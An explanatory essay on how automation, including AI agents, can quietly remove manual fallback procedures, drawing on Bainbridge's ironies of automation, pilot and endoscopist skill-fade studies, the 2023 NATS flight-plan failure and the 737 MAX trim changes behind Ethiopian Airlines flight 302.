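# Detecting when automation removes manual fallback procedures

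## What a manual fallback is and why automation needs one

A manual fallback is a way for people to keep a service running, perhaps at reduced capacity, when the automated system that normally runs it fails. Hospitals, for example, keep paper forms for when the records system is down. An organisation can lose a fallback without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose a hospital group uses an AI system to read repeat-prescription requests, check each one against the patient's record and pass it to a pharmacist for signature. After a year, somebody files a change request, a recorded proposal to alter a system or procedure, which a colleague reviews before anyone carries it out. The proposal is to close the "refills-manual" queue, which has received nothing for 90 days, remove the queue's fourteen members from their access group, and archive its help page.

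Every statement in the removal request is true, but the queue is empty only because the AI system has been working. When it stops, work requests go to that queue, and fourteen clerks with the right access and a page of instructions process them by hand. The reviewer sees an idle queue, unused access rights and an old page, and approves removing all three.

How much harm this does depends on how much work the clerks would have to do, and how soon. The minimum service is the lowest rate of work that makes a fallback useful, perhaps enough to handle the 150 urgent requests among the 2,000 that arrive each day. The tolerable outage is the longest time the service can be down before the harm is unacceptable, say four hours. Before the change, the clerks could start within an hour and handle 200 requests a day. After it, all fourteen clerks still work there, but an administrator has to rebuild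 the queue, restore their rights and find the page before they can start. If that takes two days, the hospital has no fallback.

A change is a fallback removal if people could take over at the required capacity within the tolerable time before it, but not after it. Moving the clerks to another site may therefore remove the fallback, even though nothing is deleted. Deleting instructions that stopped matching the software three years ago may not count as a removal, because the fallback was already gone.

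The service probably has other protections, but these work by getting the automated system running again, whereas a manual fallback covers the hours or days when nobody can do that. A backup copy preserves data, so the hospital can recover its list of pending requests from last night's copy, but somebody still has to process them. A rollback returns software to an earlier version, which helps when the latest update caused the fault but not when the company that hosts the AI model is offline, since the earlier version calls the same company. A duplicate machine takes over when hardware breaks, but it runs the same software on the same inputs, so a bug or a malformed file will usually stop both machines. The clerks may still need the backup copy to know which requests are pending, and in that case deleting it counts as removing a fallback.

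### Four forms of fallback

A runbook is a set of written steps for operating or restoring a system by hand. It tells staff, for example, which command to run, which valve to open or whom to phone. Documentation clean-ups can remove runbooks that are still needed. A rule that archives every page nobody has opened for a year can archive the runbook for a rare failure, because people read it only during that failure.

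In a manual workflow, people do the work themselves, as the fourteen clerks do, using a standing arrangement of queues, forms, access rights and duty rosters. This arrangement can disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. For example, a security review that removes unused access rights is good practice, but it would leave the clerks as unable to do the work as if their queue had been closed.

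A human review step puts a person between an automated output and its effect. It can serve as a fallback because someone who checks the system's decisions every day could perhaps make them without it. A team removes the step when it lets the system approve routine cases on its own, which saves hours but means the reviewers no longer see the cases every day. The step can also lose its value as a fallback while the reviewers keep their jobs. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes an organisation whose staff review changes to an important software service while an automated analysis service does much of the detailed checking. During an outage, experienced staff are supposed to review the changes instead. Gan and Gan ask what establishes that those staff can still recognise the errors, and point out that including reviewers in a process diagram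 does not establish it.

A legacy system is an older system that the automated one replaced and that may still be able to do the work. It is officially retired through a decommissioning project, with a set date and a saving in licence fees. But it can stop being a usable fallback much earlier, when someone switches off the nightly data transfer that kept it current. The system will still start, but its data will be out of date, so hospital staff might see a patient list from last spring.

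These forms depend on one another. For example, the clerks' workflow may follow a runbook that involves looking patients up in the legacy system. Retiring that system would then disable the workflow too, even if no one had changed the queue.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms, examines why a system that works well should need people to back it up. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

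Bainbridge argues that a designer may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to design the operator out. The operator keeps only the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little support. These tasks are watching the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

Operators have difficulty monitoring automation. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to monitor the source, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is faulty. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the decisions can be fully specified, the computer also makes them faster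 than a person can and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the process and unusual actions are necessary, so they ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. But they have been monitoring the process rather than controlling it, and control skills fade without use. They also lack a picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas an operator just summoned by an alarm has to act on minimal information. She describes this as a paradox, because automation gives the operator a task that is possible only for someone who is already in control.

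The damage can take years to appear. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. To show how much skill matters to the people who have it, she also describes a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Running the process manually presumably also kept those operators in practice.

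Her remedies depend on how fast the process can fail and how easily it can be stopped. Where shutdown is easy and cheap, theSystem should shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs; if that is impossible and failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. When failures are slower, operators can gain time with responses that they have practised often on a realistic simulator. They can keep their skill by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that suggestion is "laughable", she writes, then the employer must provide simulator practice. For the equipment, she recommends direct-wired displays for the main readings and automatic systems that fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is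 beyond control.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge is sceptical of written procedures, which matters to anyone who counts a runbook as a fallback. Procedures cannot cover every possibility, so the operator has to fill the gaps. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Simulators have a similar limit, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Training for extreme situations therefore has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

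Bainbridge describes as "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators who handle frequent alarms get practice in their daily work, which a plant that almost never fails doesn't provide. The prescription queue was closed because it had been empty for ninety days, but by Bainbridge's argument that was a reason to have the clerks rehearse.

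Her paper draws on laboratory and plant studies and contains no figures on how often takeovers fail. She also largely assumes that the manual controls are still there when the operator reaches for them, whereas fallback removal takes those controls away.

### How the argument has fared

Thirty years on, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, looked for the ironies in three fields that depend heavily on technology. They found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. They also found a new one in cloud computing, where cheap computing resources can lead to less dependable systems when developers bypass company procedures. Because they relied on published cases, they could not tell how widespread these ironies are. In research on business processes, *Towards a Theory on Process Automation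 Effects* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which people gradually lose the skills to take over.

Gan and Gan express the final irony mathematically, by modelling an organisation that decides how much human checking skill to maintain alongside an automated checker. The better the checker, the less extra human skill reduces errors while the checker is working, so the organisation invests less in that skill. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors on a normal day, against 86.8 percent with the weakest. When the checker first fails, staff who had a less informative checker catch 75.0 percent of errors, while staff who had the best one catch 21.5 percent, because their organisation had stopped routine practice altogether. The gap narrows to 6 percentage points within ten periods as people retrain.

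These percentages come from a model, not from measurements of a real workplace. The result also assumes that human skill and the checker can substitute for each other, whereas some tools make expert interpretation more valuable. The model adds to Bainbridge's account a case in which nobody is careless. The decision makers foresee the loss of skill and accept it because they judge that the practice is not worthwhile.

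*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) makes a different sort of criticism, aimed at the field in which Bainbridge's paper became a classic. Human factors is the study of how people and machines work together. The paper argues that the field has compared people with machines since the 1950s and found that people fall short, so it treats variation in how they work as a liability and tries to reduce it through training, procedures, design and automation. Hollnagel and Dekker think this is the wrong way round, because people always work differently from how planners imagine, and systems function mostly because people adjust to cover the difference. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams who received new monitoring equipment for heart-bypass patients. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure at all, the teams had to work out an elaborate set-up routine and repeat it before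 every operation, and they came to call the resulting display the "normal" screen.

If Hollnagel and Dekker are right, a runbook records only part of a fallback, and the rest consists of unwritten adjustments that the clerks make. They also criticize the substitution principle, the assumption that one can swap a new component into a system without unintended effects. This assumption generally holds only where the parts do not interact, but a change request that replaces a human step with an automated one usually rests on it. They argue from cases, though, and do not measure how much variation helps. A clerk who improvises can also lose a prescription, and Hollnagel and Dekker want variation to stay within acceptable limits.

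### Agents that propose the removal

In Bainbridge's plants, a human designer decided what to leave to people. Today an agent may make that decision. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, for example to edit files, change access rights or close queues. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. The time horizon measures difficulty, and agents usually finish much faster than people. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements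 above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at the company completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March.

The prescription request is trivial compared with such tasks. It takes a handful of tool calls (single actions that an agent requests from software), and an agent told to cut unused resources could both draft the request and carry it out. A human may still have to approve it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, extends Bainbridge's argument to the people who oversee agents. It describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and cites research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. A fatigued reviewer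 is unlikely to ask what an empty queue was for, which is a reason to have the agent check this before it files the request.

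## The people, tools, data and time a fallback needs

The clerks need more than the prescription queue to take over from the AI system. If one of the parts below is missing, the rest may be useless, so an agent that looks only at the object it is about to delete can fail to notice that the deletion removes the fallback.

| Part | What the hospital needs | How the hospital can lose it |
|---|---|---|
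| Instructions | A help page that matches the current software | An update changes the screens that the page describes |
| Practised people | Clerks who have recently processed refills by hand | The AI system takes every case |
| Tools and access | A queue, and the right to open patient records | The licence for the manual entry form lapses |
| Current data | A list of pending requests that clerks can read | The AI system starts storing the list in a format that only it can open |
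| Authority to act | A manager who may declare an outage and start manual work | The manager retires and nobody inherits the duty |
| Capacity | Enough clerks for the urgent requests | Requests double while the number of clerks stays the same |

Nobody deletes anything in the right-hand column, and some of these losses would never appear in a change request.

### Starting in time and keeping up

The parts also have to come together quickly, and the clerks then have to keep pace with the work. Let S be the time from the failure to the first request that a clerk completes, T the tolerable outage, r the manual rate and m the minimum service. The fallback works if:

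- S ≤ T, and
- r ≥ m from the takeover until the automated system returns.

S starts when the failure occurs, even if nobody notices for a while. Suppose the hospital takes 20 minutes to notice that refills have stopped, a manager takes 10 minutes to decide, and the clerks need 30 minutes to leave their other work and open the queue. Because these steps happen in sequence, S is one hour, well within the tolerable outage of four hours. But if the clerks have lost their access rights and the only administrator who can restore them is away until Wednesday, S lasts until at least Wednesday, however quick the other steps are.

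The rate has to hold for the whole outage, and m may rise during it. The clerks can handle 200 requests a day, which covers the 150 urgent ones, but 2,000 arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 1,800 a day. Many of those patients will have only a week or two of tablets left, so requests that are routine on Monday will be urgent by the following week. A fallback that is good enough for a two-day outage could therefore fail in a ten-day one.

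### The flight-plan failure of August 2023

In British air traffic control, a manual fallback once started immediately but could not keep up. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris reached the processing system of NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control. Two waypoints relevant to the route shared the code DVL, one at Deauville in France and the other at Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software confused them and calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace before entering it. It then shut down, as designed, to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers. The backup system ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

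According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the automated system typically processed 800 plans an hour in a busy period. Staff entering plans by hand could process about 60. The backlog per hour is the difference between what arrives and what people can handle:

800 − 60 = 740 plans an hour.

Staff at the Swanwick control centre had seven terminals for entering plans manually. Each terminal handled eight or nine plans an hour, for a total of about 60, so matching the automated system would have taken more than ninety terminals. The backlog would have grown by 640 plans an hour at the slower busy rate of 700, and by 840 at the peak rate of 900. Automatic processing was down from 08:32 to 14:27, so at the midpoint of 740 an hour, about 4,400 plans would have piled up. The Prestwick centre also had terminals,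 but its staff had learned only to make minor edits, not to enter full plans.

Manual entry began in the same minute as the failure, so the takeover was fast enough. NATS also had some spare time because its system stores flight data four hours ahead. But stored data goes out of date as aircraft change speed, height or route, and a larger store would not have helped staff keep up with those changes. NATS told the review that after about two hours there are more changes than staff can type in.

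The only way to keep the data accurate was to reduce the number of flights. Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across Europe, limited UK airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then to 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. The staff concentrated on aircraft already in the air.

They had to cope until the system was repaired, and several problems delayed the repair. The engineer who could fully restart the system was on call at home, could not do it remotely, and arrived an hour and a half after agreeing to come in. The system's design made it hard to verify the engineer's login. NATS lacked clear documentation of how its systems connected, and no single person was in charge of the incident. Staff called the manufacturer after more than four hours, and its engineers estimate that they found the solution within 30 minutes.

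Whether the fallback worked depends on how the minimum service is defined. It worked if the minimum is accurate data for the aircraft that controllers are handling, since nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. But it failed badly at maintaining a normal holiday timetable. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

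NATS estimated that adding about 200 people for the busiest seven months, at £10.75 million a year, would allow manual staff to supply 80 percent of the automated capacity. The review panel agreed that this was not justified, partly because so much typing would introduce more errors. Even if the extra staff could prevent the whole loss from a failure, they would pay for themselves only if such failures happened more often than once every seven to nine years.

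A smaller fallback, in which staff handled only the faulty plan, might have been enough. In June 2024, NATS discovered that the 2018 version of the software contained a check that would have sent that plan to staff for manual processing and let the software continue with the others. The supplier left the check out when it rewrote the software in 2021 to support new routes in the airspace that Prestwick controls. NATS had not known the check existed. The terminals and trained staff were still there, and their capacity of 60 plans an hour was more than enough for one plan, but the rewritten software no longer sent such plans to them. The Civil Aviation Authority had not audited the change because it thought the change was unlikely to introduce significant safety risks.

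### Skills that fade without practice

The staff at Swanwick normally correct the few plans that the automated system rejects, which presumably keeps them in practice. If the automation handles everything, people can lose the skill even if every page, queue and access right stays in place.

The best-known tests of how well people retain manual skills when they work with automation involve pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. All 16 had trained thoroughly in flying by basic instruments alone, but only two said they still practised it at least sometimes.

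The pilots had retained their hand-eye skills fairly well. When they flew the arrival by basic instruments, they went off course on one of 48 assignments and missed five of 48 assigned altitudes. On autopilot they missed one of 48 altitudes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which follows the aircraft's position and steps through the route, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, which suggests that they remembered how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged the point at which to break off the approach, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the recorded errors.

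The researchers also disabled the warning system without telling the pilots, and then made instruments fail. When every airspeed reading was false, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 of them followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

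The study had only 16 volunteers, and nobody had tested them before they began to rely on automation, so it cannot show how much skill they lost. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight also made more navigation errors. Following the automation closely may preserve the skill, but a correlation among 16 people is weak evidence for that. If clerks resemble pilots, after a year away they will still know how to fill in the form, but may struggle to work out which requests the AI system had left half finished.

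Manual skills can fade too. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers 16.6. The airline chose nearly all the pilots at random and scheduled them for the test, because skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer. The autopilot failed near the end of a simulated flight, and the pilots had to land by hand. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits used in a licence test. The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so lack of practice may not explain the whole difference.

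In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a hand-flown approach. According to Gan and Gan's summary, recent flying predicted the pilots' performance better than total experience or time since flight school. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend tailored training for long-haul crews, or schedules that mix long flights with short ones. However, they compared different pilots rather than following the same pilots as their practice declined.

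Pilots may not notice that they are out of practice. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, they had also rated their flying more highly than their performance justified. Clerks who tell a manager that they could still take over may likewise believe it and be wrong.

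### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The closest evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using an AI tool to spot adenomas in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

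The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still below the rate before the AI was introduced. They may have lost skill that the tool only partly replaced, but busier clinics or different patients could produce the same pattern. Bauer (2026) points out in *The Institutional Window* that critics have disputed the causal reading and that the paper carries a corrigendum. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats evidence of this kind as a signal to investigate.

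A later trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' rate after AI was removed did not differ significantly from their rate before it.

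For experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the result for that group is less certain. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. An outage is closer to the Polish case, because it interrupts people who rely on a tool every day. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that researchers need to do more to confirm the effect and that no established remedy exists.

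### Why a better checker leaves a weaker reserve

Skill can also run down by choice, as it does in the model by Gan and Gan, where the organisation with the best automated checker keeps the least human skill. The reason is that extra evidence brings diminishing returns. Their model adds up the evidence that anybody can see, the evidence that trained staff can see (K) and the evidence that the checker supplies (G). With the values in their illustration, the share of errors caught is:

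Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a score into a probability. The 0.25 is what people can detect without special training, and 1.645 is the threshold that limits false alarms to 5 percent. Putting in a first unit of human skill gives these results:

| Checker | Errors caught, no trained skill (K = 0) | Errors caught, one unit of skill (K = 1) |
|---|---|---|
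| Best (G = 16) | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Weakest (G = 2.25) | 47.5% | 58.9% |
| Out of service (G = 0) | 12.6% | 29.9% |

When the automated checker is down, the first unit of staff skill raises detection by 17 percentage points. When the checker is working, that skill adds about 11 points alongside the weakest checker and less than one point alongside the best. Because the checker works on most days, an organisation with the best one sees little benefit from training and cuts it back.

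A plan to retrain people when the checker fails is not a reserve, because their skill can fall below the level needed before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan show this with a short calculation. Suppose staff need a skill level of 1, lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and gain nothing from new training until four periods after the outage begins. Staff who start at 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 before the training helps. To stay at 1 or above, they must start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37. The required surplus grows with the time training takes. It shrinks if training is already under way, or if manual work during the outage restores the skill. The loss rate and training time are made up for the example, so an organisation would have to measure its own.

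An organisation that enters an outage without a reserve can still become more cautious. In the illustration, accepting false alarms on 20 percent of sound cases instead of 5 percent raises detection at the start of an outage from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. But every false alarm takes time to resolve. If the hospital's pharmacists query four times as many sound prescriptions, they will sign fewer per day, and the manual rate may drop below the minimum service level.

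Another option is to set a minimum detection rate in advance. Requiring staff to catch at least half of all errors in any outage would raise costs by about 15 percent for the organisation with the best checker. Organisations with weaker checkers would pay nothing extra, because they already maintain that much skill.

### How much practice is enough

Bauer, who studies whether liability terms in a contract can signal that a professional is still able to work without AI, gives a formula for the share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill constant:

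h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here π is the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, φ is how much people learn from working through those cases, and γ is how fast their skill fades when they don't work through cases themselves. If people work through a share h of all cases, they learn from the ones where the AI fails, so they gain φπh in skill. They lose γ(1 − h) on the remaining cases. The formula gives the value of h at which the gain equals the loss.

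For software development, Bauer assumes a failure rate of 30 percent and gets a share of 0.75, which implies that γ is 0.9 times φ. If the AI failed in only 10 percent of cases and nothing else changed, the share would rise to 0.9 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.90. People would have to work through nine cases in ten instead of three in four, because they would have fewer AI failures to learn from. For radiology, where Bauer assumes a failure rate of 10 percent, the share is 0.92.

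An employer who followed these figures would save little labour by using AI. But the figures depend on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. Pilots seem to maintain their handling skills through ordinary flying, and a clerk who processes a straightforward refill by hand presumably gets some practice. If people also learn from routine cases, the necessary share is lower and does not have to rise as steeply as the AI improves. Bauer also chose the inputs to fit published evidence, including the disputed colonoscopy result, rather than estimating them from data on the occupations.

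Regulators require much less practice. Under the American rules that Gan and Gan describe, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, roughly a tenth of full-time hours. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

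A minimum number of landings does not guarantee skill. The long-haul captains tested by Haslbeck and colleagues had averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days. At that rate they would make about ten in 90 days, more than three times the American minimum, yet a quarter of them went outside the limits. The reactor rules are stronger because they require performance tests as well as a minimum number of shifts.

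Gan and Gan propose the same combination for people who check automated work: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test without the tool, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. For the clerks, that could mean processing a few refills by hand each week and occasionally checking a batch that contains known errors. The test needs to be fairly large. In Gan and Gan's illustration, 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones are too few to reveal the skill lost in a single period, so a small annual test could miss a decline for some time.

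## How airliners kept and lost manual control

Even a pilot who has stayed in practice needs controls that a person can move. The Boeing 737 has kept such controls since the 1960s. Cables run from the cockpit to the tail, and a wheel beside each pilot's knee adjusts the tail by hand. Since then, changes to manuals, switches and software have reduced what pilots can do with that wheel. In March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX tried to use the wheel and could not make it work.

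### Cables, tabs and the trim wheel

Manual reversion is the switch from powered or automatic flight controls to control by the pilot's muscle force. The 737's tail has two kinds of surface for raising or lowering the nose. The horizontal stabiliser is a small wing that tilts slowly as a whole. The elevators are hinged flaps along its rear edge that respond quickly when a pilot pulls or pushes the control column.

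EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigators, describes how the pilot controls the aircraft's elevators. Cables carry the control column's movement to two hydraulic units in the tail, each with its own supply, and these units move the elevators. If both supplies fail, the pilot has to move the elevators through the cables, against the pressure of the air.

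Small tabs on the rear edges of the elevators make manual control possible. When an elevator moves one way, rods move its tab the other way, so the passing air helps push the elevator. *Boeing 737-73V, G-EZJK* (2010), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, calls the tabs critical for manual control after a double hydraulic failure. The rudder would take too much force for a pilot to move unaided, so it has a standby hydraulic supply.

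Pilots can't pull hard on the control column for long, so they trim the aircraft by tilting the stabiliser until the nose stays where they want it with no force on the column. Normally an electric motor tilts the stabiliser by turning a long screw, the jackscrew, when a pilot presses a thumb switch or an automatic system sends a command. With the motor off, a pilot folds a handle out of the trim wheel and cranks it about 15 turns for each degree of stabiliser movement.

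Satcom Guru's *Trim Cutout with Severe Out-of-Trim Stabilizer can be difficult to recover* (2019), an article by the former Boeing avionics engineer Peter Lemme, explains why pulling the column can make the trim wheel harder to turn. If the stabiliser has tilted too far nose-down, the pilot pulls the column to keep the nose up. This raises the elevators, and the air presses down on them. The stabiliser pivots like a seesaw, so this pressure at the back pushes its front edge up. But the pilot has to crank the front edge down to trim nose-up, so the harder they pull, the harder the wheel is to turn. The electric motor is strong enough to overcome this load, but a person may not be.

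Under the American rule on control-system failures, an aircraft must be able to continue flying and land "without requiring exceptional piloting skill or strength" after any single failure, and after any combination of failures that the manufacturer has not shown to be extremely improbable. Whether the 737's trim wheel met that standard depended on how far out of trim the aircraft was and how fast it was flying.

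### Four changes to stabiliser trim

Boeing's older instructions told pilots how to relieve the load on the trim wheel. Lemme reproduces a passage, which he found quoted elsewhere, from a 737-200 training manual of February 1982. If slowing down and other methods failed, pilots were to use a "roller coaster" technique. To trim nose-up, they raised the nose well above the horizon with the elevators. Then they slowly relaxed their pull on the column, which took the load off the jackscrew, and cranked the trim wheel while the nose dropped below the horizon. They repeated this until the aircraft was in trim. A Boeing magazine had given similar advice for the 707 in 1961.

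The training manual for the 737NG, the generation before the MAX, covered this much more briefly. It warned that correcting the trim might take effort by both pilots, and that in the worst cases they might have to "aerodynamically relieve the airloads to allow manual trimming". The only method it gave was to speed up or slow down towards the speed at which the aircraft would be in trim.

People have since disputed whether Boeing removed the technique or only reworded it. The shorter text kept the principle of relieving the air loads, which is what the roller coaster does, but left out the steps. A pilot who had never seen the older text would have had to work out from the word "aerodynamically" that raising the nose meant letting it fall first. Lemme quotes no reason for the shorter wording. The change narrowed the option of using the wheel in the most extreme cases, which are also the cases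 that crews are least likely to have practised.

Boeing also changed two switches on the console between the pilots. On the 737-700, an NG model, one of them cut out only the automatic trim. AAIB's report confirms this by describing a test in which the maintenance manual instructed pilots to cut out the autopilot's trim but leave the main electric trim available to help them recover from an upset. On the MAX, according to EAIB, moving either switch to cutout cuts all power to the trim motor. The automatic systems and the pilots' thumb switches then no longer work on the stabiliser, and the pilots can move it only with the wheel.

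Lemme wrote that he had yet to understand why Boeing made this change. On the 737NG, a crew that suspected a fault in the automatic trim could turn it off and keep using the motor, which no switch position on the MAX allowed. The loss was arguably small for crews who followed the written procedure, because the 737NG manual already required crews to set both switches to cutout before folding out the handles, which left them with only the wheel on either aircraft.

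Pilots have reported that the trim wheel is smaller on later 737s than on early ones, but its dimensions and Boeing's reason are hard to establish. A smaller wheel needs more force at the handle for the same load on the cables, about 11 percent more if the radius is one tenth smaller.

The last change concerned the control column. On every 737, pulling or pushing the column operates switches that stop the trim motor from working against the pilot. If the stabiliser starts to run nose-down and the pilot reacts naturally by pulling back, the stabiliser stops. This was a problem for software introduced on the MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically trimmed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. MCAS worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. Its purpose was to make the column heavier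 to pull at high angles of attack, as American rules require.

Pilots in that situation would be pulling back on the column, so the column switches would have stopped MCAS. According to EAIB, this is why the designers changed the switching so that pulling back no longer stopped nose-down trim while MCAS was active. This is the only one of the four changes whose reason is given in an official report. Pilots could still interrupt MCAS with their thumb switches, but it could start again five seconds after they let go.

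*Stabilizer Trim System* (2022), a safety analysis released by the American regulator, concluded that the MAX's trim changes complied with all applicable rules and that pilots could continue the flight and land without exceptional skill or strength after any single failure of the trim system. On flight 302, however, the trim motor followed the flight control computer's commands, but the computer had received faulty data.

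### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The aircraft took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Moments later, the angle-of-attack sensor on the left side of the nose began to give false readings. It soon read 74.5 degrees, while the sensor on the right read about 15. After the crew retracted the flaps and the autopilot disconnected, MCAS responded to the false reading by moving the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds. A unit is one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down. The captain was pulling on the control column with a force of about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

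The captain trimmed up briefly with his thumb switch, but MCAS trimmed down again five seconds after he stopped. He countered it for nine seconds, which brought the stabiliser back to 2.3 units. The first officer then suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. According to The Air Current's *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations*, Boeing's guidance to crews was to use these switches and then crank the trim wheel by hand.

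The switches worked, and the stabiliser did not move when MCAS issued a third command five seconds later. But the aircraft was still far out of trim, only about 1,500 feet above the airfield, and flying at 332 knots and accelerating. For the next two and a half minutes the crew pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. Both pilots had to pull to raise the nose, which sank when only one did.

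About a minute after the cutout, the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try it by hand. The cockpit recorder picked up a click like the sound of the handle folding out. About five seconds later, the first officer said this was not working either, and the captain asked him to go back to pulling.

To return the stabiliser to 4.6 units, where it had been before MCAS first moved it, he would have had to make:

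(4.6 − 2.3) × 15 ≈ 35 turns.

The aircraft was now flying faster, so somewhat fewer turns might have been enough, but he probably could not have completed even one. *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, a forum post that quotes the investigators' 2020 report, describes simulator tests with the stabiliser at about 2.5 units. The wheel was "barely movable" even at 220 knots, and the testers could not complete a turn. Flight 302 was flying at about 340 knots when he tried.

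The advice that remained in the 737NG manual would not have helped much. A stabiliser set nose-down is in trim only at a higher speed, and the aircraft was already at the top of its permitted speed range. Whether the roller coaster manoeuvre would have worked is uncertain, because the pilots would have had to raise the nose well above the horizon and then let it fall, and they were struggling to hold it level with little height to spare.

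This fallback started quickly but was too slow, like the manual entry of flight plans at Swanwick. The first officer had the handle out within seconds of the captain's permission, but he could barely move the stabiliser.

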